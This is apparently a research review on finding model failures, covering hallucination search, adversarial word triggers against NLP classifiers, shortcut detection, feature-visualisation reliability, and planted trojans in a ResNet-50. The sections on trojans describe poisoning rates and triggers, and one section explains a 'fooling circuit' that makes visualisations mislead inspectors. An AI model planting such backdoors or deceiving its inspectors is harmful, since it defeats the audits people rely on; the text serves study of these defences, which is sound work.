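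Reading a word written across a picture is a mistake only if the question is about the object. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) demonstrates this with an image encoder that accepts instructions. Given a picture of one ImageNet class with the name of another written across it, the encoder could represent either the word or the object, depending on the instruction. Under a typographic attack, ordinary models classified 48.31% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and the new encoder did significantly better when the prompt told it to ignore text. So part of the fault lies in how the user poses the task, which is hardly possible with an ordinary classifier.

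### Asking about an object that isn't there

DASH, the 2025 method of Augustin and colleagues, keeps most of the image method by restricting the answer to one word. It asks, for example, "Can you see a dam in this image?" and requires a yes or no. The search changes the inputs C of a diffusion model, which produces an image q(C), to minimise

−log p("Yes" | q(C), question) − log(1 − p_det(object | q(C))).

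"Yes" serves as the target class. The second term, where p_det is the object detector's confidence, prevents the search from simply generating a dam. The diffusion model needs only one denoising step, so computing the gradient takes fairly little compute.

The search for real photographs then has four steps:

1. Generate 50 images for each object, and retrieve the 20 most similar photographs to each from a collection of billions.
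2. Keep the photographs for which the vision-language model answers "Yes" and the detector finds nothing.
3. Retrieve 50 similar photographs for each one kept, remove near-duplicates, and test these too.
4. Group the photographs that fool the model into clusters of similar images.

Step 3 separates systematic errors from accidental ones, because a photograph that fools the model by accident should have few neighbours that also fool it. Across three models, DASH found more than 19,000 clusters containing over 950,000 images. One version of LLaVA-NeXT reported dams in photographs of waterfalls, an error an engineer might have guessed, but also in pictures of cartoon frogs, orange leaves and bare feet. Queries written by a language model found only the errors in scenes with water.

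A cluster doesn't show why the model answers "Yes". PaliGemma, another of the three models, reported leopards in photographs of beads. Augustin and colleagues point out that beads with a leopard pattern exist, although the beads in this cluster had no such pattern. That is a reasonable guess at the cause, but they did not test it by changing the beads.

The detector also makes mistakes. Augustin and colleagues checked 3,800 of PaliGemma's supposed errors by hand and found that 5.2% of the photographs contained the object and another 7.8% were ambiguous. Supposed errors were wrong more often in POPE, a standard test for the same kind of error. Of the 137 cases in which POPE's labels counted PaliGemma's "Yes" as wrong, 25.5% contained the object.

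The wording of the question also affects how often the models fail. Across 11 wordings, LLaVA-NeXT's two versions still answered "Yes" to about 80% of their own failure images on average. PaliGemma averaged 71.6%, but only 31% when the question was "Is [object] in the image?", which resembles a question from its training. Testing PaliGemma with only that wording would miss most of the failures.

Some models may be fooled more often because they are more inclined to answer "Yes". Augustin and colleagues compared three versions of LLaVA-NeXT that differed only in their language model. The version that PaliGemma's failure images fooled most often also said "Yes" most often when the object was present (87% of the time, against 81% for the version fooled least often). Newer models did better. On average, the images fooled Qwen2-VL-72B 18% of the time and Llama 3.2-VL 11% of the time, and neither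 model was much worse at recognising real objects. But when Augustin and colleagues selected photographs that fooled both of these models and checked them by hand, GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in the selection, wrongly reported the object in 23.3% of them.

### Training a model to ask the questions

DASH looks for one kind of error, and someone must supply the list of objects. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, keep the photographs unchanged and search for questions that the model answers wrongly. They use three vision-language models: a questioner that writes two questions about each photograph, an answerer, which is the model being tested, and a verifier that decides whether each question is valid and each answer correct. Training updates only the questioner.

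Words have no smooth latent, so the questioner learns by reinforcement. It writes several sets of questions about a photograph, and training makes the sets that earn more than the group's average reward more likely. The reward for a question is

R = λ₁ · (D₁ + D₂) · V · (1 − C) − λ₂ · (1 − V),

where the λs are weights and the terms are:

- V, which is 1 if the verifier finds the question grammatical, self-contained, answerable only from the image and unambiguous, and 0 otherwise.
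- C, which is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.
- D₁, which is high when the question differs in meaning from earlier ones that the answerer got wrong on the same photograph.
- D₂ = 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of questions in memory that begin with the same two words.

A valid question therefore earns a reward only if the answerer gets it wrong, and the reward is larger if the question is new. Jain, Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter questioner on 1,000 photographs, against an answerer of the same size. They compared it with the untrained questioner and with ConMe, an earlier prompting method that uses the model's first replies to write harder questions.

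| Questioner | Valid questions answered wrongly | Distinct skills probed | Variety of opening words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2% | 109 | 0.30 |
| ConMe | 39.9% | 107 | 0.30 |
| Trained, full reward | 47.6% | 126 | 0.53 |
| Trained, without D₂ | 56.5% | 118 | 0.19 |
| Trained, without D₁ or D₂ | 66.7% | 108 | 0.16 |

The paper's conclusion reports "16% more failures", but the numbers it compares, 126 and 109, are counts of skills. Language models labelled and grouped the skills each valid question requires, whether or not the answerer answered it correctly. The improvement in finding failures is the rise from 39.9% to 47.6%.

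The last two rows show why the failure rate alone is a poor measure of a diagnostic search. Without the rewards for variety, the questioner kept reusing a few templates that usually caused errors, such as "How many". This version produced more errors than any other but covered almost the fewest skills.

These results depend on the models used as judges. The verifier used in training was Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking, and the main paper doesn't report how often it was wrong. Jain, Yang and colleagues computed the final scores with a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, which makes it less likely that the questioner succeeded only by exploiting the verifier's quirks. People agreed with Gemini 80% of the time on whether a question was valid, and 75% of the time on whether the answer was wrong.

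If the disagreement on a quarter of the answers comes from random errors by Gemini, those errors would shrink the measured gain. Suppose Gemini misjudges 25% of answers regardless of whether they are right. A true failure rate p would then be measured as 0.25 + 0.5p, so the measured gap of 7.7 points would correspond to a true gap of about 15. The errors could produce a false gain only if Gemini wrongly rejected more of the answers to the trained questioner's questions. That is quite possible, because those questions are more complicated. One asks which traffic light is immediately left of a train and south-west of a stop sign above it, and a judge could easily get that wrong too. Jain, Yang and colleagues say their human study confirms that the gains reflect genuine failures.

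With the same questioner and a newer answerer with 8 billion parameters, the failure rate fell to 29.4%. Failures on noticing fine differences dropped from 58.2% to 12.2%, but failures on recognising signs fell only from 57.5% to 49.9%. No answerer tested was larger than this, so the results may not hold for the largest models of 2026.

"Sign recognition" is also a vague diagnosis. An engineer can use it to decide where to look, but it doesn't identify a feature that they could add to or remove from a photograph.

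### Errors that recur in captions

*Symbal* gives more specific descriptions. It searches captions that a model has already written for a false statement that tends to appear when the image contains a particular object. The method splits the captions into sentences and clusters the sentences by meaning. A vision-language model checks each sentence against its image, and a language model describes what the sentences in the least accurate cluster have in common. Symbal then clusters the images paired with those sentences and names the object that accompanies the error.

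Grouping the sentences before judging them makes the method much more accurate. On natural images, it correctly named the false statement on its first guess in 92.8% of tests, compared with 41.9% when it judged sentences one by one and summarised all those it rejected. Grouping probably helps because a judge's scattered mistakes average out within a cluster, leaving the errors that the captioner repeats.

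These tests used 420 collections in which the researchers had planted a false statement alongside a chosen object. Symbal's top five guesses included both the statement and the object in 63.8% of them. The best competing method, a language model given a sample of the data and asked directly to find the pattern, reached 17.1%. Symbal did much worse on chest X-rays, with 28.3% when it had no correct report for comparison. The planted errors were also whole sentences, which suits Symbal because it splits captions into sentences.

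In captions of everyday photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B falsely mentioned a handbag 3.1 times as often when the picture contained a bus, and a television 13.5 times as often when it contained a desk. The 13-billion-parameter version made nearly the same mistake with computer monitors, so using a larger model didn't remove it. These ratios show association, not cause. Streets with buses also contain people, who often carry bags, and the model may be responding to the people. An engineer could test this by removing the bus from the photograph and asking for a new caption.

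### Searching over words

For text, the closest relative of an adversarial patch is a universal trigger, a short string of words that causes the same wrong answer when someone adds it to almost any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues introduced these in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019). A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, by a vector called its embedding. The model's loss L is a smooth function of the embeddings even though the words themselves are discrete, so the gradient can still suggest which word to try:

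1. Start with a meaningless trigger such as "the the the" and add it to a batch of inputs.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the target answer with respect to each trigger word's embedding e.
3. For every word in the vocabulary, with embedding e′, estimate the change in loss from swapping it in as (e′ − e) · ∇L.
4. Try the words with the lowest estimates, keep the best, and repeat.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a word is usually a large change, so the search has to test the candidates directly. Averaging over a batch makes the trigger work across inputs, as averaging over photographs did for feature-level patches.

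But this search does not favour meaningful triggers. One trigger for a sentiment classifier was "zoning tapping fiennes", and an engineer can learn about as little from that as from a patch of noise. The triggers for SNLI, an inference dataset, were more useful. Each SNLI example has a premise and a hypothesis, and the classifier decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Adding one word such as "nobody" to the hypothesis lowered accuracy on entailment examples from 89.94% to 0.55%.

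Wallace and colleagues compared the triggers with the training data and found that the successful words were strongly associated with the wrong label. The crowdworkers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses often just negated something when asked for a contradiction. A classifier could therefore learn that "nobody" means "contradiction" without comparing the two sentences. The researchers found this shortcut, the text equivalent of the chest drain, by examining the triggers.

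The attack was much less successful at making classifiers answer "entailment". Wallace and colleagues suspected that classifiers choose that label based on word overlap between the two sentences. No fixed trigger can raise the overlap for every pair, so a search for trigger words would miss this shortcut even if every model relied on it.

Some of these errors may also not be real errors. Putting "nobody" in front of a sentence usually makes it ungrammatical, and a reader could reasonably take it as a negation and answer "contradiction". The association in the training data is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the fall in accuracy.

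### Shortcuts as executable rules

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, search over rules instead of words, so they can express a shortcut like word overlap. They examined BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of 2018 and 2019, after training them as classifiers on MNLI, a successor to SNLI. Their method works as follows:

1. Show a language model training examples without their labels and ask for surface patterns. Each pattern comes with a one-line program that returns true or false for any example.
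2. Run the programs, repair or discard the faulty ones, and merge duplicates. This reduced 625 candidates to 172.
3. Keep the rules that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another, and select the top ten.
4. Check whether the classifier predicts that label too often on examples where the rule is true but the label is wrong.
5. Have GPT-4o rewrite examples so that the rule becomes false while the relation between the sentences stays the same. The program confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the relation has survived.
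6. Measure how far the rewriting lowers the classifier's confidence in the associated label. The rule counts as a cause if the average drop is statistically significant and exceeds three percentage points.

The table shows five of the ten rules. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the rule is true, divided by the odds when it is false.

| Rule | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in confidence (points) | Confirmed in |
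|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| The hypothesis contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Both contain an absolute word such as "all" or "never", negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "All", "always" or "every" in the premise; "no", "none" or "never" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

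Nine of the ten rules passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The method thus found both the negation and overlap shortcuts without anyone naming them in advance. It also showed that the two models differ, which a study of the dataset alone could not have done.

Ravuru and Srivastava are right that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, but the last row, which they cite as evidence, is a weak example. Its drop of 7.4 points is close to the drop for negation, which passed the test. The rule in the last row is true for only 1% of contradictions, so it may have failed because there were too few examples to reach significance.

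### Did the edit change the meaning?

A small change of wording can turn a contradiction between two sentences into something else, and the classifier would then be right to change its answer. This is less of a problem with images, since an edited photograph of a bee is usually still recognisable as a bee. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. If the other six had each lowered the classifier's confidence by the full 100 points, they alone would have produced an average drop of 6 points. That assumption is extreme, but the resulting drop is close to the smallest effects that passed, which were just under 7 points. It is too small to explain the 15-point effect for shared words.

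As with the generated pictures of flies, comparing models helps here. For three of the contradiction rules, removing the pattern lowered RoBERTa's confidence by less than 3 points. If the edits had often changed the meaning, its confidence should have fallen further, so BERT probably uses those patterns.

As another check, Ravuru and Srivastava tested sentiment classification. They found lists of words such as "terrible" and "superb" that were strongly associated with a label, but removing these words barely changed BERT's confidence, and none of the 13 lists they tested passed. This suggests that rewriting a text doesn't by itself disturb the classifier much. BERT may still rely on sentiment words, because a negative review had to stay negative after rewriting, so the editor could replace "terrible" with another negative word that BERT recognised equally well.

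The method can't distinguish core features from spurious ones. For a classifier of toxic comments, the rule with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot". Removing them lowered the classifier's confidence in "toxic" by 66.8 points. Ravuru and Srivastava list this feature as spurious, but they exempt sentiment words because these are what the task measures, and insults are surely part of what makes a comment toxic. Other rules picked out mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which are much more clearly spurious.

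The edit test therefore also works on text, where checking the edits is more reliable. A program can verify with certainty that a pattern is gone, whereas a CLIP filter can only estimate whether an edited photograph matches its prompt. However, the method can detect only patterns that fit in a short program. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it misses shortcuts based on topic or style, and that an edit can't keep everything else in a sentence fixed. They also often removed several patterns at once, so a measured drop may overstate the effect of any single one.

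An edit test on a chatbot needs one judge for the edited prompt and another for the reply. If the first is right 94% of the time, the second is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will be right in only about 70% of tests. The two accuracy figures come from different tasks, so 70% is only a rough estimate, but an engineer would still need many edited prompts to detect a small effect.

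## Is the feature a person names the cause of the error?

A patch may look like a traffic light to people but fool the network through patterns that nobody notices, which Casper and colleagues call "hidden motifs". They also pasted a photograph of a real traffic light beside a bee. That photograph can't contain a pattern that the search produced, but pasting it in changes several other things about the picture, so the traffic light may still not be the cause of the error.

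### Rival causes

Suppose that a network often answers "fly" when someone adds a traffic light to a picture of a bee. Several other explanations would fit:

- **Hidden texture.** Ordinary photographs also contain fine patterns that a network can use and people overlook. Pasting in many different photographs of traffic lights helps, because they are unlikely to share an accidental pattern.
- **Occlusion.** The traffic light covers part of the bee, perhaps the part that the network needs.
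- **The pasted edge.** A pasted rectangle has a sharp, straight border, which is rare in nature. When Casper and colleagues later planted trojans that patches would trigger, they blurred the patches' edges so that the network would not simply learn to react to the border.
- **Attributes that change together.** A picture of a traffic light may also bring in a dark box, a pole and some sky.
- **Generator error.** If a generator drew the whole scene, it may have drawn something other than a bee.

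An engineer can separate these explanations by combining four tests:

1. Insert the named feature into new natural images.
2. Remove it from images on which the network fails.
3. Repeat both tests with a matched control, such as an unrelated object of the same size, in the same place and with the same kind of edge.
4. Repeat everything on held-out images, which nobody used to find or choose the feature.

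### Sufficiency and necessity

Inserting a feature tests whether it is sufficient for the error, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. Both results depend on which images are tested. In one planted trojan, Casper and colleagues trained a network to classify wallets with a green star as orangutans. For every such training image, they also put the star on an image of another class and left that image's label unchanged, so that the star would cause the error only on wallets. The star then caused the error on 98% of wallets. An engineer who tested it only on dogs might wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

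For accidental faults, the effects are usually weaker, and the control matters more. Suppose a network outputs the target class for 5% of plain photographs, 30% of the same photographs with an unrelated control patch, and 40% with the named object. The object adds 35 points, but only 10 are specific to it, because the control patch adds 25 by covering part of the picture and introducing an edge. SNAFUE's success rate subtracts only the rate on plain photographs, so it would count all 35 points as the object's effect.

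The removal test can mislead in the same way. Out of 100 photographs, 40 fail with the object in place and only 5 fail without it. Removing the object corrects at least 35 of the 40 failures, so it looks necessary for nearly all of them. But if the engineer replaces the object with the control patch, up to 30 photographs may still fail, and the swap may correct as few as 10. The exact number depends on whether the same photographs fail with the object and with the patch, so comparing the two versions of each photograph is better than comparing averages.

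Removing an object from a real photograph is harder than adding one, because the editor has to fill in whatever was behind it. The filled-in area may change the network's prediction. Erasing irrelevant objects of about the same size gives a rough idea of how often that happens.

A gap of 10 points could also be luck. If the true rate is 30% and the engineer uses 50 photographs, the standard error is about 6.5 points. If the engineer tries ten objects that are no better than the control, and their results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 40% on average. Its expected score on new photographs is still 30%, so the last test on the list is worth doing.

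The choice of control also matters, because a plain grey square may disturb the network in ways that a real object would not, and a control that resembles the target class would hide a real effect. Using several unrelated objects is safer than relying on one.

### How much do synthetic images tell people?

Engineers often get the idea for which feature to test from synthetic images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much people learn from such images. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature map (a single channel of a layer) in GoogLeNet and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were synthetic feature visualisations in some trials and ImageNet photographs in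 others.

The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with the synthetic images and 92% with the photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment, 23 people scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and visualisations that looked especially interpretable were not significantly more helpful than randomly chosen ones.

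One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage, because the participants were making predictions about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly supposed to tell people how a network behaves on natural inputs, and that advocates of synthetic images had claimed these images show more precisely what a unit responds to because they are free from the constraints of real photographs. That is a good answer for an engineer who wants to predict failures. The test was deliberately easy, since the two photographs came from opposite extremes of activation, and scores would probably be lower on ordinary pairs.

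But a participant can predict correctly without knowing what causes the feature map to respond. If a feature map responds to bird feeders, its most activating photographs may all show hummingbirds at feeders. A participant who thinks it detects hummingbirds will still choose correctly most of the time. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants found the right image, and they don't know how people did it. Real photographs may be a better source of guesses than synthetic images, but researchers still need to test those guesses by changing one thing and seeing what happens.

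### When a visualisation shows the wrong thing

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a feature visualisation can be unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. They added a "fooling circuit" to GoogLeNet. For example, given one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts, the circuit adds a new unit and a small classifier that tells photographs from synthetic visualisations. The new unit copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the doughnut unit when the input is a visualisation in progress. Anyone who visualises the new unit therefore sees a doughnut, although the unit does not respond to doughnuts in photographs.

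The small classifier was right on 99.49% of held-out images. When Geirhos and colleagues scrambled the visualisations of the entire last layer this way, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also built a version without a classifier for a ResNet-50, using the fact that visualisations usually activate units much more strongly than any photograph does. They added computations that are inactive up to the highest activation they had observed on natural images and dominate above it. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy did not change.

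Both tricks require someone to tamper with the network. Geirhos and colleagues concede that this will rarely be a plausible threat, so they also tested an unmodified GoogLeNet. For each class, they compared the activations from its visualisation with those from its photographs, layer by layer. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 is typical of photographs of different classes. For the first two-thirds of the layers, the score was close to 0, meaning that a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as to photographs of pizza. The score rose only in the last third.

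Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. This seems a little too strong, since participants in Borowski's study learned something from them. The practical advice from Geirhos and colleagues fits both results. They recommend using visualisations for exploring rather than confirming, and combining them with other methods, including real images.

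Geirhos and colleagues also prove that a more refined visualisation could not remove the problem entirely. Suppose someone knows which inputs activate a unit most and least, and how strongly. If the unit's activation runs from 0 to 1, a guess of 0.5 for any other input is never off by more than 0.5. No method that uses only this information can guarantee a smaller error, because another network could share the same two extremes and respond differently to other inputs. Strong assumptions about the unit can make a better guarantee possible, but knowing that it belongs to a trained neural network is not enough. The theorem concerns guarantees, so a visualisation may still be informative about a typical network.

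A feature-level patch is also found by searching for an extreme, so the same caution applies. The layer-by-layer comparison would be a useful test of patches, because a synthetic patch and a real traffic light that fool the network in the same way should activate similar units in the middle layers as well as near the output. SNAFUE matches synthetic patches to photographs only in the penultimate layer, and earlier layers may have processed inputs differently even if they reach similar activations there. Pasting in a real photograph would expose the fooling circuit, since the circuit's false doughnut has no effect on natural images.

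### Explanations of faults that nobody suspects

Another way to look for the cause is to explain the network's ordinary predictions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this reveals a spurious feature that the user doesn't already suspect. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

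To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they ran a sufficiency test. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the model had not assigned to the chosen class, then measured how many moved into that class. They called a model spurious if more than 85% moved, and normal if fewer than 10% moved for every signal and class. The normal models are a kind of control, because they show that the signal has little effect on a model that never learned to use it.

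The attribution maps often highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. On hand X-rays containing the tag, four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for models that relied on it, and between 0.46 and 0.61 for normal models, which ignored it. A traffic light highlighted on an attribution map is therefore weak evidence that the traffic light caused the error.

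Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been told about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers for classifiers that relied on a spurious signal.

| Explanation shown | Participants not told | Participants told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
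| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew what to look for and saw the concept scores tended to reject the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked when the signal was unknown. The results in the table are slightly better than that, because all three explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3 among participants who had not been told what to look for. The explanations apparently made these participants less sure of the model without showing them what was wrong.

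In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the measurements in that study were hard to interpret. In their toy example, even maps of random noise scored 0.965 on Adebayo's similarity measure for known signals, while ideal maps scored 1. They proposed training a second classifier to predict from an explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. If the classifier's accuracy is no better than 50%, the explanation probably contains no useful information about the fault.

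Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple shapes for each kind of artefact, and reserved 30 of each for the final test. When the artefact was a small square, the second classifier was right 79.9% of the time using attribution maps and 88.7% using influential training images. It did well even on images of the affected class that did not contain the square. The explanations therefore contained much information about the fault, though Cardozo and colleagues add that people often could not see it.

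The two results are compatible because the second classifier learned from 140 models already labelled as faulty or sound, while an engineer with one model and an unknown fault has no such examples. Explanations might one day help detect that a model is faulty, but detecting a fault this way would not identify the feature responsible.

### What standard should an explanation meet?

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a 2026 position paper, argues that explanations should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A reproducible explanation holds up on repeated runs and on unfamiliar inputs, and a predictive one can be used to predict what the model will do in a new situation. The paper rates four families of interpretability methods, and in its ratings none meets all three standards. Attention maps, which show what parts of an input a model attends to, meet none. The ratings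 are judgements rather than measurements, and the paper is mostly about language models.

Its main example shows why a feature's name can fit every known case and still be wrong. A model translates "the doctor" into the Spanish masculine form, and a certain neuron is active whenever it does so. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest a bias, or men, which would not. No sentence from the training data can show which it detects, so someone has to test cases that fit only one description, such as a female doctor or a male farmer.

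The bee example has the same problem. Casper and colleagues stated their hypothesis in terms of "colorful balls", and a traffic light is only one object that fits. An engineer could test this by pasting in some coloured balls, and then a black-and-white traffic light. If the balls produce the label "fly" and the black-and-white traffic light doesn't, "coloured circles" is the better name for the feature. An engineer who blames traffic lights would look for failures beside roads and might overlook a bee on a toy or on a bunch of balloons.

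A claim that meets the standard would state the change, the images it applies to, the model's expected answer and the size of the effect. One such claim would be that, in new photographs of bees, pasting in a traffic light makes the model answer "fly" at least 10 percentage points more often than pasting in an unrelated object of the same size. Anyone with the model could check this in an afternoon. UNMASK already sets a numerical threshold of this kind for text.

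### One failure and the whole model

An explanation can be faithful to one failure and leave most of the model unexplained. The theorem of Geirhos and colleagues is about predicting a unit's response to every possible input. An engineer who wants to stop a network from mistaking bees for flies needs much less. The traffic light only has to be one cause of that mistake, which may have other causes too.

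The hand X-rays illustrate the difference. Adebayo and colleagues sorted hands into five age groups and put the hospital tag only on the pre-puberty group. If a model learned to rely on the tag, the tag can faithfully explain why the model assigns a tagged X-ray from another group to the pre-puberty group. But the tag can't help the model tell the other four groups apart, so the model must use something else for those, which could be the bones or another shortcut that nobody has found.

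## Do the tools help people find bugs?

Judging a tool is harder than testing one explanation it suggested, because nobody has a complete list of a network's accidental faults. If a person looks at patches made for an ordinary network and can't name an object, the tool may have missed a fault, or there may have been no such fault to find. In 2023, Casper and colleagues therefore planted known faults, 12 trojans, in a ResNet-50 and measured how often images from different tools helped people pick out the trigger. Because they knew each trigger, they could mark every answer right or wrong.

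### Twelve planted faults

Casper and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it for two more passes over the data, after altering a few of the images or their labels. They used three kinds of trigger:

- For a patch trojan, they pasted a small picture at a random position in one of every 3,000 training images and changed the label to the target class.
- For a style trojan, they redrew one of every 3,000 images in the colours and texture of another picture, such as a jaguar's coat, and changed the label.
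- For a natural-feature trojan, they left the images alone. They used an object detector to find photographs that already contained, say, a fork, and relabelled about one in every 1,500 training images.

| Trigger | Kind | Images affected | Wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
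| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jelly beans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin (a monkey) | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any | Mobile phone | 37.2% |
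| Doughnut | Natural feature | Any | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The success rate is how often the trigger produces the wrong answer on validation images. It is much lower for the natural features, probably because forks in ordinary photographs vary in size, shape and visibility, while the emoji always looks nearly the same. Casper and colleagues consider the natural-feature trojans the most realistic of the three kinds, since any network trained on ImageNet will learn to associate forks with something, usually food. The network's accuracy on ordinary validation images fell by 2.9 percentage points after the extra training.

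### Attribution maps with the trigger in view

Before the main study, Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on an easier version of the task. They used 100 images that already contained a patch trigger, and ran the methods on the ResNet-50 and on a VGG-19 with the same patch trojans. Each method's score was the correlation between its map and an ideal map with a value of 1 on the patch and 0 everywhere else. For comparison, they also scored a simple edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image and uses no information about the network.

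Most of the methods struggled to beat the edge detector. Five of them, including the plain gradient, did better on average, "but not by much", according to Casper and colleagues. Only occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time and records how the output changes, beat it consistently. The task suited occlusion because occlusion is in effect a removal test and the trigger was a single compact square. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion is known to perform poorly on very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

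The scoring was a little harsh. If the network had learned to react only to the emoji's smile, a map that highlighted just the smile would be faithful but would still lose marks for ignoring the rest of the patch. Even so, a tool that does no better than an edge detector is of little use to an engineer, especially since using it requires already having a picture that contains the trigger.

### Nine ways to draw a trigger

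The main study tested tools that need no such picture, because they synthesise or search for the trigger:

- Feature-level patches, in the original version and in the version that fine-tunes the generator.
- SNAFUE, which looks for natural photographs that affect the network as those patches do.
- Ordinary adversarial patches, optimised pixel by pixel.
- TABOR, a security tool designed to reconstruct triggers.
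- Four versions of feature visualisation. Two maximised the target class's score and two maximised internal neurons that support the class. Within each pair, one built the image from waves (a Fourier representation) and the other used a small pattern-drawing network.

Casper and colleagues recruited 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw ten images per trojan from a different method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine methods. For each trojan, people chose the trigger from eight options, which often had similar colours or meanings. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

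The best method led people to the right answer 49% of the time, but some of those answers were lucky guesses. If people who recognised the trigger always chose correctly and everyone else guessed at random among eight options, the proportion r who recognised it would satisfy r + (1 − r)/8 = 0.49, so r would be about 42%.

On average, the best methods included both kinds of feature-level patch, SNAFUE, and the visualisations of the target class that used the pattern-drawing network. TABOR and the Fourier visualisations showed no convincing success. Visualising internal neurons worked less well than visualising the target class. Casper and colleagues think this is because a network usually recognises a trigger through many neurons together, while pictures of individual neurons add distracting features. If so, the early copy-paste attacks, which started from individual neurons, probably missed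 many bugs.

No method revealed the style triggers. Some scores on these were above the 12.5% expected from guessing, but Casper and colleagues suspect this was a coincidence. TABOR's images looked essentially like noise, and the noise may have resembled the right option more than the wrong ones. People forced to choose don't choose at random, so a score slightly above the guessing rate is weak evidence that a tool works.

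The group that saw images from every method did best overall, but its lead over the best single method was not statistically significant. Different methods failed on different trojans, in ways that were hard to predict, so someone who saw nothing useful in one method's images might recognise the trigger in another's. This group also saw nine times as many images, so the study doesn't show whether variety or quantity helped. Showing people 90 images from the best single method would have separated the two effects.

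SNAFUE can miss a trigger even when that trigger is among the images it searches. In a separate check, Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to SNAFUE's collection of natural images. SNAFUE included the true trigger among its ten selected images in only two of the four cases.

They also tried to replace the human participants with CLIP, which would have made such comparisons much cheaper. CLIP did worse than people and was less consistent.

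### The 2024 competition

The SaTML conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning ran a competition on the same network from September 2023 to March 2024. The first challenge was to beat 49% in the survey, using ten images or captions for each of the 12 trojans. The second was to identify, by any means, four more natural-feature triggers that the organisers had kept secret.

Yun's group set the new record with RFLA-Gen2, their modified generator of feature-level patches. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion (FEUD) second. It has three stages:

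1. Optimise a patch to produce the target class, with a penalty if the patch resembles that class.
2. Describe the patch in a sentence with the help of a CLIP model.
3. Give the patch and the sentence to a diffusion model, which redraws the patch as a more natural picture.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives FEUD's score for each trojan. It is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on planted faults. FEUD's scores average 44.8%, so the winner was the only entrant to pass the old mark of 49%. FEUD averaged 59% on the patch triggers and 63% on the natural features, but 12.5% on the style triggers, the rate expected from guessing.

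The averages don't show how much results varied between triggers. People recognised the clownfish 92% of the time but the apple only 3%. With 100 participants, 3% is too far below the 12.5% expected from guessing to be chance, so the pictures must have led people towards a wrong option. FEUD's description for the apple was "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands". A diffusion model can turn a vague patch into a clear picture, but that picture may show the wrong thing if the patch or its description is wrong.

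The table lists the guesses submitted in each entry for the secret triggers. The heading of each column is the wrong answer that its trigger produced.

| | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True trigger | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
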